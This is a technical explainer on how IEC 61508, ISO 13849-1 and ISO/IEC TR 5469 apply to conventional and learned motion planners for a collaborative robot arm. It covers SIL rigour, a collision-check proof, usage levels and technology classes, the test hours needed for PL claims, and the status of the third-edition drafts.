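The architecture divides the software into modules and defines how they detect faults. For example, a watchdog timer can stop the arm if the program does not reset the timer on schedule. Developers may include existing software, such as an open-source planning library, if its makers followed IEC 61508 from the start, if it is proven in use, or if the developers assess it afterwards, which takes a full specification and a review and test of all its code. Proof in use requires records of how many copies are running, for how long and with what faults. A planning library rarely has such records, and a new version every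 few months would interrupt them.

Programmers write the code in a subset of the language that leaves out error-prone constructs. Reviewers check the code at every SIL, after an analysis tool has removed the trivial mistakes. The program also contains assertions, which check that values make sense, and these have to stay in the version that runs in the factory.

Module tests give each module known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Because a path search can have many acceptable outputs, its test has to check properties of the path, for example that it starts at the arm's present posture, ends at the goal and touches nothing in the model. Integration tests then show whether the modules work together and whether they work on the actual computer. Developers have to specify these tests during design so that they don't fit them to the finished code.

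Verification compares the output of each phase with its input, such as the code with the design. Validation tests the finished software against the safety requirements in every operating mode. People other than the developers should carry out the validation, using pass criteria fixed in advance in the validation plan. In the example cell, they might move a dummy into the arm's path at 1.6 metres per second from many directions. Simulation can supplement such tests, but testing remains the main method.

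After release, any change needs an authorized request and an impact analysis, which identifies the affected modules and the phase developers must return to.

The SIL determines how strictly developers have to do all this. The table follows the 61508 Association's guidance.

| Requirement | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the specification | Structured language | Structured language | Semi-formal, such as state diagrams | Formal, in mathematical notation |
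| What module tests must exercise | Every entry point | Every statement | Every branch | Every condition |
| Minimum rigour of the evidence | R1 | R1 | R2 where available | Highest available |
| Who assesses the software | Independent person | Independent person or department | Independent department or organization | Independent organization |

R1 evidence has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with tests an engineer chooses by judgement. R2 evidence has objective criteria, such as measured test coverage. R3 evidence rests on systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. Where the table gives two kinds of assessor, a complex or novel design calls for the more independent one, so a separate department would probably need to assess a planner at SIL 2.

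Executing every statement is a weak test of a planner. A few paths may run every line of a collision check, but a six-joint arm has about 2 × 10¹⁵ postures if each joint moves through a full turn in one-degree steps. Checking a million postures per second would take 69 years for a single arrangement of obstacles.

### What "not recommended" means

Part 3 lists techniques for each phase and marks each as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or without a recommendation, depending on the SIL. In Table A.2 of the 2010 edition, which covers software architecture, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" (row 5) and "Dynamic reconfiguration" (row 6) have no recommendation at SIL 1 and are not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The example function needs SIL 2, so its developers have to know whether these rows apply to the planner.

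Developers may use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor, much as they would when leaving out a highly recommended one. The justification refers to Annex C, which lists the properties that a technique may help or harm. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), AI may endanger correctness with respect to the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictability, and a design that people can verify and test. The developers would have to show how the planner achieves each of these by other means.

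### Two readings of the AI row

Many readers take row 5 to cover all AI. This reading appears in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* and in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices. Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The best argument for the broad reading is the list of properties in Annex C. Lundteigen points out that training data specify an AI system only implicitly, that nobody can review its functions as they would ordinary code, and that its performance may degrade over time. These problems arise regardless of what the AI is used for.

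The wording of the standard supports a narrower reading. The title of row 5 refers to fault correction, and the rows before it are also ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes, retries and graceful degradation. Part 7 describes the technique as support for forecasting and correcting faults, for maintenance and for supervisory actions, with rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. The first edition of Part 7 cited a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules. The description changed little in 2010.

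In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, support the narrow reading of row 5. In their view, AI that reacts to faults in the control system would make it unpredictable, but AI built into the control function "would be a feature". *AI at work* (2021) also describes the row as covering AI functions for error correction. The Bureau of Indian Standards text supports this reading indirectly. It marks most of the techniques in Table A.2 as applicable to AI technology that can meet existing standards, which would make little sense if row 5 ruled out AI from SIL 2 upwards. It also notes that rows 5 and 6 are under review for a future edition.

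The broad reading is also a problem in practice because row 5 could then count against a search algorithm with no learned components. IEC 61508 does not define AI, and textbooks have long taught path search as an AI method.

The narrow reading therefore fits the text better. Under that reading, row 5 would apply if a camera failed and a neural network filled in the missing part of the image so the arm could keep working. Row 6 would apply if one of two planning computers failed and the software moved its tasks to the other, since Part 7 describes dynamic reconfiguration as a way to keep a system working despite an internal fault. Planning a path around the worker falls under neither row.

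Using a learned planner at SIL 2 is still difficult. The developers no longer have to defend a technique that the standard advises against, but they do have to specify, verify and validate the planner, and the problems Lundteigen lists complicate each step. Braband and Schäbe propose treating the AI as a statistical model and assigning it part of the function's allowance for dangerous random failures. In the example, if the hardware has a PFH of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ leaves 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the model's errors. Supporting that figure by experience alone would take about 3.75 million hours without a dangerous error, or 430 years in a single cell. Braband and Schäbe consider such numbers hard to reach and rely mainly on analysis of the model, which becomes harder as the model becomes more flexible.

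### Separating the search from the check

A conventional path search avoids the dispute over AI but still needs a suitable design to meet Part 3. The first edition of Part 7 describes one, the recovery block, in which a program tests its own result and tries an alternative if the test fails. The 2010 version of Table A.2 no longer lists the recovery block but still includes assertions, which can test a result in the same way. In the planner, the search would propose a path and a collision check would test it. If no path passed in time, the arm would carry out the last approved stop, as it would with a shield.

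Safety then depends on the check, the world model, the timing and the stop. A poor search makes the arm stop more often but does not endanger anyone, provided the search can't take memory or processor time from the check. Developers can focus their evidence on a much smaller program.

Many search algorithms have no useful upper limit on how long they take. Those that try random postures are more likely to find an existing path the longer they run, but they can't guarantee finding it by a deadline. Suppose a planner takes 20 milliseconds on average and 400 milliseconds once in 10,000 cycles. At ten cycles per second, the long delay occurs about every 17 minutes. If a worker moves towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 metres per second, they come almost a metre closer during the extra 380 milliseconds, so the separation distance has to allow for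 the slowest case.

Table A.2 includes cyclic operation with a guaranteed maximum cycle time. Developers can meet this by ending the search at a deadline and reserving the rest of the cycle for the check. If they limit the check's work, they can calculate the longest time it needs. With at most 100 postures per path, seven moving parts and 40 obstacle shapes, it makes at most 28,000 distance calculations, which take 56 milliseconds at 2 microseconds each. If the cameras report more than 40 shapes, the software has to merge some or stop the arm. Distance calculations often work by repeated approximation, so each needs a limit too, and the program has to treat an unfinished one as a collision. Other programs on the computer can still delay the check, so a separate watchdog should stop the arm when a cycle overruns.

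**Random sampling.** Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. If developers fix the seed, the same image and starting posture always give the same path, so testers can reproduce a failure. A change of one millimetre in the image may still lead to a very different path. Developers can also replace the random draws with a fixed list of postures that they have examined in advance. Neither measure is essential to safety if a sound check follows the search, but both make faults easier to find.

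A search usually stores each new posture, so the memory it needs depends on the situation. Part 7 warns against allocating memory while a program runs, because the compiler cannot check it beforehand and one piece of data may overwrite another. Developers can reserve a fixed amount at start-up. If each posture takes 64 bytes, a limit of 100,000 postures needs 6.4 megabytes. When the space is full, the search returns a "no path found" result. Many planning libraries allocate memory as they run, so their users would have to rewrite them or keep them separate from the safety-related software.

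### Proving the collision check

A check that tests the arm only at intervals can miss a thin obstacle between two postures. Developers can rule this out with a calculation. Suppose that, between posture A and posture B, each joint turns steadily through an angle Δq. No point on the arm can travel further than

L = r₁|Δq₁| + r₂|Δq₂| + … + r₆|Δq₆|

where each r is the greatest possible distance from that joint's axis to any part of the arm, gripper or workpiece beyond it. If dA and dB are the distances to the nearest obstacle at the two postures, the whole movement is free of collisions whenever

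dA + dB > L

To see why, suppose a collision occurs at a posture a fraction f of the way from A to B. No point has moved more than f × L since A, so dA is at most f × L. No point has more than (1 − f) × L left to travel to B, so dB is at most (1 − f) × L. Then dA + dB is at most L, which contradicts the condition.

For example, suppose the base joint turns 0.04 radians with a reach of 1.5 metres, and the elbow turns 0.05 radians with a reach of 0.8 metres. Multiplying each angle by its reach gives 6 and 4 centimetres, so L is 10 centimetres. If the distances at the two ends are 6 and 5 centimetres, the movement is safe because they add up to more than L. If they are 3 and 4 centimetres, the condition fails, so the program tests the posture halfway between and applies the condition to each half, where L is 5 centimetres. If the program reaches its limit on the number of postures it can test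 without getting an answer, it rejects the path. As a result, it rejects some usable paths close to the bin walls.

The same argument works when people are moving if the program measures the distance to all the space a person could reach by the end of the step. Developers also have to add a margin for errors in the model and for the arm's deviation from its path.

A formal proof counts as R3 evidence, which is more than SIL 2 requires. The 61508 Association allows developers to reduce module tests where the proof covers the same functions, but they still have to test timing and show that the code does what the proof describes.

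### Checking the world model

The proof covers only collisions with objects in the model. Developers can verify how the software handles the model, for instance that it rejects impossible values and old images. The model's accuracy depends on the sensors and on the people who measured the cell.

The software can detect some errors during operation. It can compare the position of the bin's rim in each image with the recorded position and stop the arm if they differ by more than a centimetre. It can also detect a frozen camera by checking whether a counter in each image has advanced.

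Requirements for detecting people are harder to specify. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of software that must detect all pedestrians on a road, for which developers would have to define every possible case, including a person in a wheelchair. It contrasts this with standards for protective sensors, which define detection through measurements, such as the number of pixels that must return a value within a tolerance. In the example cell, developers can avoid having to recognize people by treating every object that is not in the recorded layout as a person, and any space the cameras can't see as occupied. A worker who leans over the bin then blocks the view and causes a stop, so many of the interruptions that the new design was meant to prevent may continue.

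The table shows how far developers can specify and verify each part of the planner.

| Part of the planner | What developers can specify | How they can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | No contact with the model anywhere on an approved path | Proof, with tests of the code |
| Deadline and stop | The longest cycle and the response to an overrun | Timing analysis and tests on the actual computer |
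| Path search | The form and limits of a path, but not which path | Tests of properties, with the collision check after every search |
| Model of fixed objects | Positions and tolerances | Measurements in the cell and checks during operation |
| Detection of people | Size, speed and position of objects, but not every appearance of a person | Tests with objects, for the conditions that the tests cover |
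| Neural policy that outputs motion directly | Limits on its output, but not a full rule for its behaviour | Tests on a sample of situations |

A learned planner that outputs a complete path can replace the search, because the same check can run on that path. If developers rely on a neural policy without a check, they have neither a full specification nor a proof, and tests on a sample of situations are weak evidence for SIL 2.

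### Computed plans and changed programs

Every software modification needs an authorized request and an impact analysis. This rule applies to the program and to the settings and data that the developers verified with it. The planner produces a new path on every cycle, but the path is an output, like the stop signal from a scanner, so producing one is not a software modification.

| Event in the cell | Treatment under Part 3 |
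|---|---|
| The search finds a new path | Normal output |
| The cameras locate the worker in a new place | Normal input |
| The planner saves successful paths and reuses them | Normal input, if the collision check tests each path again |
| The integrator cuts the minimum clearance from 5 to 3 centimetres | Modification of verified settings |
| The owner fits a longer gripper | Modification of the geometric data |
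| The developers install a new version of the planning library | Modification of the program |
| A neural network adjusts itself while the arm works | Dynamic reconfiguration, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text |

If the planner reused saved paths without testing them again, its behaviour would depend on unverified data that grew every day. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes a network that learns on an individual robot from one that its developers update at intervals, because the developers' updates can go through the normal modification process.

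### Software rules in ISO 13849-1

For machine builders who follow ISO 13849-1, the 2023 edition covers software requirements in Clause 7 and validation in Clause 10. ISO moved the general validation rules to Clause 10 from the companion standard, ISO 13849-2.

ISO 13849-1 distinguishes embedded software, which a manufacturer builds into a device such as a scanner, from application software written for a particular machine. It also distinguishes limited variability languages, in which programmers connect ready-made function blocks, from full variability languages such as C++, in which they can write any program. Most safety controllers use limited variability languages. Application software made from blocks that an assessor has already examined can follow a shortened lifecycle, but application software in C++ has to meet the same requirements as embedded software.

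ISO 13849-1 lists its own measures for embedded software up to PL d, including a documented specification and design, modular code, reviews, functional tests and an impact analysis after changes. PL c and d require more measures than PL a and b. For PL e, the standard generally refers developers to IEC 61508-3 at SIL 3. The developers of a C++ planner that protects one worker at PL d could use the shorter ISO 13849-1 list. If three people were around the bin all morning, the function would need PL e and the developers would have to meet IEC 61508-3.

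Even at PL d, the shorter list is a weak basis for a planner because it covers program quality but does little to address random search or the accuracy of a world model. Builders who choose IEC 62061 cannot use a shorter list. According to the 61508 Association, the full rigour of IEC 61508 applies as soon as developers move from limited languages to a language such as C or Ada.

An integrator may one day be able to buy a collision check that its maker has already validated. Under ISO's draft of the next ISO 13849-2, an integrator who uses a validated safety controller doesn't have to validate the inside of the device again, but does have to validate its settings for the machine. For a collision check in the example cell, these settings would include the positions of the bin and fence, the size of the gripper and the heaviest part it carries.

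## Classifying learned software by its use and its verifiability

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no category for learned software such as a neural policy, but engineers can classify it using the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. They assign a usage level, based on how directly the software affects a safety function, and a technology class, based on how far developers can show that it meets safety requirements. The two together indicate which rules apply.

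### Usage levels

| Level | Place of the AI technology | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system | Make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system | Support the function, for instance with diagnostics, without making its decisions |
| B1 | Only in the development of a safety-related system | Help to create a function that can decide automatically |
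| B2 | Only in the development of a safety-related system | Help to create a function that cannot decide automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function | Affect the function indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function | Nothing that affects the function, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an example of level C: an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Level C also covers AI that clearly adds some risk reduction but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. For level D, the text suggests a sandbox or a hypervisor, which isolate programs on the same computer from each other.

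The levels do not account for how serious an injury could be. A planner that protects the worker from a bruise and one that protects the worker from a crushed hand are both A1 if they make the safety decisions. The integrator therefore still has to derive a PL or SIL from the risk, and the result is the same whether or not the function uses AI.

### Technology classes

Software is in Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, the existing standards do not work and no known set of methods would achieve that reduction.

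To determine the class, developers choose the properties the software needs in its application, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They do this for three stages: collecting data, deriving knowledge from the data (including training), and producing outputs. For each property, they look for methods that can achieve it and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. If they find methods for all the properties, the software is in Class II.

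A conventional path search is probably in Class I. The text defines an AI model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, so the geometric model of the cell could count as one. Calling the search "AI" on that basis makes no practical difference, because developers of Class I software follow the existing standards anyway.

One neural network can contain elements of different classes. The C++ library that multiplies the network's numbers is in Class I because it is ordinary code that developers can review under IEC 61508-3. The learned parameters (the numbers that training produces) are more likely in Class II or III. Tests of the code reveal little about the parameters. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so a single camera image can execute nearly every line of the code, and testing almost immediately meets the SIL 2 requirement that every statement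 run at least once.

Learned software can also be in Class I if people can understand what it has learned. Suppose a program learns a formula with three coefficients that predicts the arm's stopping distance from its speed and load. An engineer can compare the coefficients with the physics of braking and check the formula over the whole range of speeds and loads. Developers can also study a complex model, extract a rule from it and write the rule as conventional software. They usually cannot do either with a model that has millions of parameters.

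### How the two scales combine

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | Existing risk reduction concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate set of methods known in 2024 | Not allowed |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

The Bureau of Indian Standards text presents this table as an example classification, and a technical report imposes no requirements. The entry for Class III describes the state of knowledge at publication. A planner could move from Class III to Class II without a change to its code if researchers developed a convincing method for the property it lacked.

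At levels A1 to C, developers may train the software only before it goes into use. A planner that adjusts itself on every pick gradually moves away from the behaviour that the testers approved. Elsewhere, the text only advises very careful consideration before using self-changing software at these levels. An integrator who wants a planner that learns in the cell should still aim for level D, where the table clearly allows it.

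Freezing the planner doesn't guarantee that it stays correct. The text describes "concept drift", in which the right answer changes although the inputs look the same, such as when a learned distance limit becomes wrong because a machine runs faster. In the example cell, the arm needs 1.05 metres of separation at 1 metre per second, but 2.08 metres at 2 metres per second. If the owner doubled the speed, a planner trained at the lower speed would still keep to the shorter distance, and the camera images would look normal.

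### A learned planner in four roles

A planner that alone keeps the arm away from the worker is at level A1, because it makes the decisions of the safety function. If it is a neural policy that outputs motion directly, it is probably in Class III at present, because many different movements around a worker are acceptable and its developers have no specification that separates them from the dangerous ones. They might argue for Class II because both worked examples in the Bureau of Indian Standards text place deep networks there, but those networks interpret images. If a proven collision check tests every path before the arm moves, the check performs the safety function. The text describes this kind of design change as effectively a conversion to level C.

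A planner that works behind independent safety functions is at level C or D. With the scanner at the opening, only the worker's visits determine how often the stop has to act, so the planner is at level D if it cannot otherwise interfere with the stop. With speed and separation monitoring, the planner's steering changes the demand rate, which is the text's example of level C. Read literally, the table has no adequate method for a Class III planner at that level, even though a separate function stops the arm.

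That result seems too strict for a well-designed cell. An integrator who designs the stopping function for constant demands has already allowed for the worst possible planner. This is a good argument for level D if the integrator has also dealt with brake wear from frequent stops and with any data, such as part weights, that the planner supplies to the safety functions. An assessor could still insist on level C and ask for evidence about the planner itself.

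A planner used only as a diagnostic is at A2. Suppose a conventional planner steers the arm around the worker, while a learned planner with its own camera computes a second path. Ordinary software compares the two and stops the arm if they differ widely. The text warns that the evaluation of a diagnostic can change with its role, and the PFH shows why. Suppose the hardware of the conventional channel develops two dangerous faults per million hours:

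| Share of faults that the learned planner catches | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|
| 90% (the designer's claim) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 60% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| None | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the learned planner catches only 60 percent, the function is still in the PL d range, but its PFH exceeds the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ that ISO 10218 sets for a single channel. With no useful diagnostic, the PFH is in the PL c range. The claimed grade therefore depends on the learned planner, even though the planner never moves the arm. A designer who reaches the required PFH without counting the diagnostic can treat it as extra protection, a use closer to level C.

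A planner used only during development falls under level B1 or B2. For example, engineers might let a learned planner propose 200 evasive movements, check each one and store them in the safety controller, which chooses among them when the worker comes close. B1 fits the wording best because the finished function decides automatically. B2 could also apply if "automated decision-making" is read as referring to the learned planner, whose proposals a person reviews. The choice makes little difference because the table treats the two levels alike.

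The engineers are in a much better position here than at A1 because they have a finite list of 200 stored movements. They can apply the proof for the collision check to each movement, and a bad proposal does no harm if they reject it. The IEC draft of a new Part 4 of IEC 61508 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which does not depend on any other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. Measuring the clearances in the cell would be direct, and running a collision-checking program would be indirect. The draft of the new Part 3 also includes a binding annex on confidence in off-line support tools, under which developers plan how they will use a tool and classify it in the context of that use.

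Level B applies only if the planner helps develop a safety-related system. If engineers use it to prepare ordinary production movements and the scanner protects the worker, the planner has no part in the safety function and the movements resemble those in a taught program.

| Role of the learned planner | Usage level | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alone keeps the arm away from the worker | A1 | That methods exist for every property the planner needs, which is doubtful for a neural policy |
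| Works behind independent safety functions | D, or C if it affects them | That the safety functions cope with any command and any demand rate |
| Checks a conventional planner | A2 | The share of faults that it catches, if the PFH depends on it |
| Proposes movements during development | B1 or B2 | That every stored movement is safe |

### The mobile-robot example

The Bureau of Indian Standards text applies the scheme to a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. The designers divided its software into two domains. The application domain receives tasks, maps the building and navigates. The safety domain contains the emergency stop, speed limitation, muting (the temporary suspension of a safety function) and the protective stop, which is the only function that uses machine learning.

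Cameras around the platform send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever appears at each point of the image. Conventional software, which developers can validate under existing standards, turns the resulting depth image into a three-dimensional view and sends a stop signal to the motor if anything is too close. The network and its depth image are at A1 because the software uses them to stop the motor without human intervention.

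The text puts the network in Class II after listing the properties the network needs. These include specifiability, robustness, interpretability and resistance to "domain shift", a difference between the training environment and the warehouse. The text examines only one property in detail, verifiability. Developers have to define what a correct output is, choose the range of inputs to evaluate, and relate the network's performance to existing standards for protective sensors. The criteria include performance indicators for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and the complete data set, as well as test plans and stopping criteria fixed in advance.

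None of these criteria includes a number. The example therefore shows that developers can find methods for each property, but it doesn't show that a particular network would reach PL d with them. Two assessors could accept the same methods and still disagree about whether the results were good enough.

The example also concerns perception, not planning. A depth network has one correct answer for each pixel, so testers can check its output against a laser measurement. The platform's navigation software, the part that resembles a motion planner, is in the application domain and outside the safety function. Route planning and steering are likewise out of scope in the text's other worked example, a car with a camera network. Developers who want to put a planner at A1 therefore have no worked example to follow.

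### How many hours of testing a planner would need

Testing without analysis of the planner is the most direct approach. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in N hours is then

e^(−λN)

To claim PL d or SIL 2, the developers must show that λ is below 10⁻⁶. The test must be long enough that a planner with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting e^(−N/1,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives N = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million hours. This calculation is the basis of the 3/N rule of thumb for operating experience.

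| Claim | PFH below (per hour) | Hours without a dangerous failure | Years in a single cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |

These figures allocate the whole PFH limit to the planner, so any allowance for hardware faults lengthens the test. One dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement for PL d from 3 million to 4.7 million hours, and two failures raise it to 6.3 million.

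After a failure, the developers would probably have to start accumulating operating hours again, because they would retrain the planner. With conventional software, they can often correct one fault and show that the rest of the program is unaffected. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that training data added to reduce one risk can also change how a network handles others. The old version's hours are then weak evidence for the new one.

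The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real work. Three million hours with a worker who always approaches upright from the left provide little evidence of how the arm will respond to one who stumbles in from the right. The testers must also notice every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody, so they have to record the distance between the arm and the person throughout and count every violation.

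A cautious test needs 3 million hours with a person or dummy within reach of the arm, equivalent to 45 million visits of four minutes. The worker spends 24 minutes a day in the cell, so 3 million hours of ordinary production would include only 50,000 hours with a person present. Running only those 50,000 hours with a dummy would count the worker's limited time in the cell twice, because it has already lowered the requirement from PL e to PL d in the risk graph.

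A thousand simulated cells running at ten times real speed would get through 3 million hours in less than two weeks. It is harder to show that simulated workers, cameras and brakes behave enough like real ones to support a claimed failure rate of one per million hours.

Testers can also concentrate on difficult cases. The text suggests raising the share of rare but harmful events in the test data, so that their frequency reflects the risk. Suppose that one visit in 1,000 is difficult, such as one where the worker trips, and that the planner never fails in the other 999. The 45 million visits then contain 45,000 difficult ones, and a rig that stages one every minute would finish in about a month. If difficult visits are ten times as common as assumed, the testers need 450,000 trials. They also need separate evidence that the easy visits are safe. The saving therefore depends on how well somebody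 understands where the planner fails.

Three million hours of operation is not unusual for a mass-produced component. *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) gives the requirements in IEC 61508-2 for claiming field experience with hardware. The strictest version requires 10 million operating hours and at least two years with at least ten devices in different applications, and the least strict requires 10,000 hours and one year. About 570 devices running continuously reach 10 million hours in two years, so a chip that sells by the thousand can easily meet the hours requirement. The device must also stay essentially unchanged, which regular retraining would prevent. Meeting these requirements is one measure against design faults and doesn't by itself establish a PFH. IEC has revised the "proven in use" annex in Part 7 for the third edition of IEC 61508, adding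 new explanations and examples.

Some specialists doubt that such statistics suit software at all, and *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes their use for evaluating safety-related software as controversial. The objection has some force because a planner's failures are systematic, and chance enters only through the situations the planner meets. The Bureau of Indian Standards text accepts statistical evaluation but calls it a relatively novel approach, and notes that it gives a confidence interval on the error, not a hard upper bound.

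### Evidence besides test hours

Much of the evidence for a Class II network comes from how developers build it. The training data replace a written specification, so the Bureau of Indian Standards text connects the data to the hazard analysis. Developers check that the data include every hazardous scenario in the analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and contain enough diverse examples of each. They also check that the results stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

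In the example cell, the developers might describe each scenario by five attributes, such as the lighting, the worker's clothing, the worker's posture, the fill level of the bin and the position of the arm. With four values for each attribute, there are 1,024 combinations. The text's annex on verification suggests stricter coverage for more demanding requirements:

| Coverage | Fewest scenarios needed |
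|---|---|
| Every value at least once | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 16 |
| Every group of three values | 64 |
| Every combination | 1,024 |

Covering every pair of conditions would reveal that the planner overlooks dark clothing in dim light, if that combination alone causes the fault. The 64 scenarios could still miss a fault that also requires a crouching worker and a nearly empty bin. Such coverage shows that the developers have considered each type of situation, but it does not measure how often the planner fails in each, so they still need many varied trials per scenario.

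Labels, the correct answers attached to training examples, also need checking, because wrong labels are one of the main causes of learning errors. In the text's car example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third marks a random 10 percent. A planner's labels are harder to check this way, because two experts may steer the arm around the worker differently and both be right.

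When developers have no correct answers to check a planner against, they can compare its output with that of a well-tested alternative, a method called back-to-back testing. According to the text, two networks trained on the same data are likely to share the gaps in that data. A conventional planner is a better reference, although testers must decide which differences between the two planners matter.

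Developers who use simulation results as evidence have to show that the simulator suits the purpose of the test, can reveal the faults in question, has correct code and produces results that match measurements in the real cell. Physical tests provide those measurements and can also expose hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Once the cell is running, records of incidents and near misses show whether the assumptions still hold.

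Methods that explain a network's decisions contribute less to justifying its safety. A heat map can help developers find mistakes by showing whether the planner reacted to the worker's arm or to a shadow. But according to the text, understanding part of a network is not enough to justify its safety, because the remaining layers can invalidate the explanation.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, states that developers must close the gap between AI methods and conventional standards with alternative safety arguments. It groups these arguments under ten "pillars", from hazard analysis, data and verification to human factors and maintenance, which developers should consider together. It describes no generally agreed norms for good practice with AI, and recommends a precautionary approach where the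 consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty. For a planner that could crush a hand, this approach favours an independent safety function over a long safety argument about the network.

### Criticism of the model behind the scheme

Ladkin, who works at a safety consultancy in Germany, objects to the description of AI underlying TR 5469. The wording Ladkin quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so developers can often handle it under IEC 61508. This division describes some systems well, such as a theorem prover that uses a separate procedure for arithmetic.

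It does not describe adaptive control, in which a neural network helps steer a machine and may keep learning while it does so. NASA used such networks to keep research aircraft controllable when some control surfaces no longer worked. The network sends commands to the actuators, and a wrong command can directly cause harm. Unlike a library, the controller therefore embodies the goals of the application and has a safety role. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers. The same objection would apply to a neural policy, which turns camera images into joint movements.

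The published wording addresses part of this. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the two elements are a model and its parameters, and the parameters contain the knowledge about the application's goals. The library-like element is the code that computes with them. This fits a neural policy, whose code is routine and whose learned parameters determine where the arm goes. Ladkin also criticized the lack of a definition of "model". The published text defines an AI model but still does not define "algorithm".

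According to a note in the text, its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions. A planner works in such a loop, because each movement changes the next camera image. Suppose a neural policy makes an error of 2 millimetres towards the bin wall in every step, at five steps per second. Each step would pass a test on recorded images with a tolerance of 3 millimetres, yet after four seconds the gripper would be 4 centimetres off course. Developers therefore have to test a planner in motion, so that its own outputs affect the images it receives next.

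Ladkin proposes assessing models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is traceable if it can output the reasoning behind an answer. Ladkin requires an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating range. This requirement is clearer than a list of properties but harder to meet, because testing cannot cover every input.

Ladkin also warns that courts and other outside organizations may treat an IEC document as a statement of good practice even if it contains no requirements. An integrator who disregards the table should therefore record the reasons.

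### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has brought the classes of TR 5469 into the revision of IEC 61508 as "software technology classes". The drafts circulated in 2025 are inconsistent about what this means. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SIL to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A developer could thus claim a SIL for the computer that runs a Class III planner, but not for the planner.

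The corresponding sentence in the draft of Part 3 is garbled. IEC wrote that Part 3 applies to Class I and then, after a semicolon, named Classes II and III without a verb. The sentence could mean that the software rules apply to all three classes, or some words, perhaps a condition or an exclusion, may be missing. The narrower reading is more plausible because developers must use Part 3 with Part 1, which excludes Class III software.

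The two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. One of the clause numbers cited in Part 1 is that of the definition of direct verification in the IEC draft of Part 4. This suggests that the disagreement comes from poor coordination between the parts, not from a decision to admit Class III.

IEC's final draft of Part 3 reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, and voting on the final drafts of Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. The catalogue entries for both parts record the close of voting but no result, and Part 1 is still marked as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

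According to its summary of changes, the final draft of Part 1 clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence, human factors and security. IEC says the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. This fits the 2025 draft, which leaves the detailed rules for learned software to another document. The summary doesn't list the classes, so it's unclear whether IEC kept the 2025 wording and how it resolved the conflict with Part 3.

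### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The external document for Class II software is TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says it is the work of a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function (level A), AI as a tool for developing safety functions (level B), and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI (level C or D). It applies to all types of AI technology and gives specific details on machine learning.

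Unlike TR 5469, TS 22440 will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as a document to be used with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508. A developer with a Class II network at A1 would follow IEC 61508-3 for the ordinary code and TS 22440 for anything the existing rules do not cover.

TS 22440 is behind IEC 61508 in the approval process. The Serbian standards institute lists Part 3, which contains the examples, as a committee draft, a stage several steps before publication. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first and keeps the 2025 wording, its scope will include Class II software on condition that developers meet requirements that have not yet been published.

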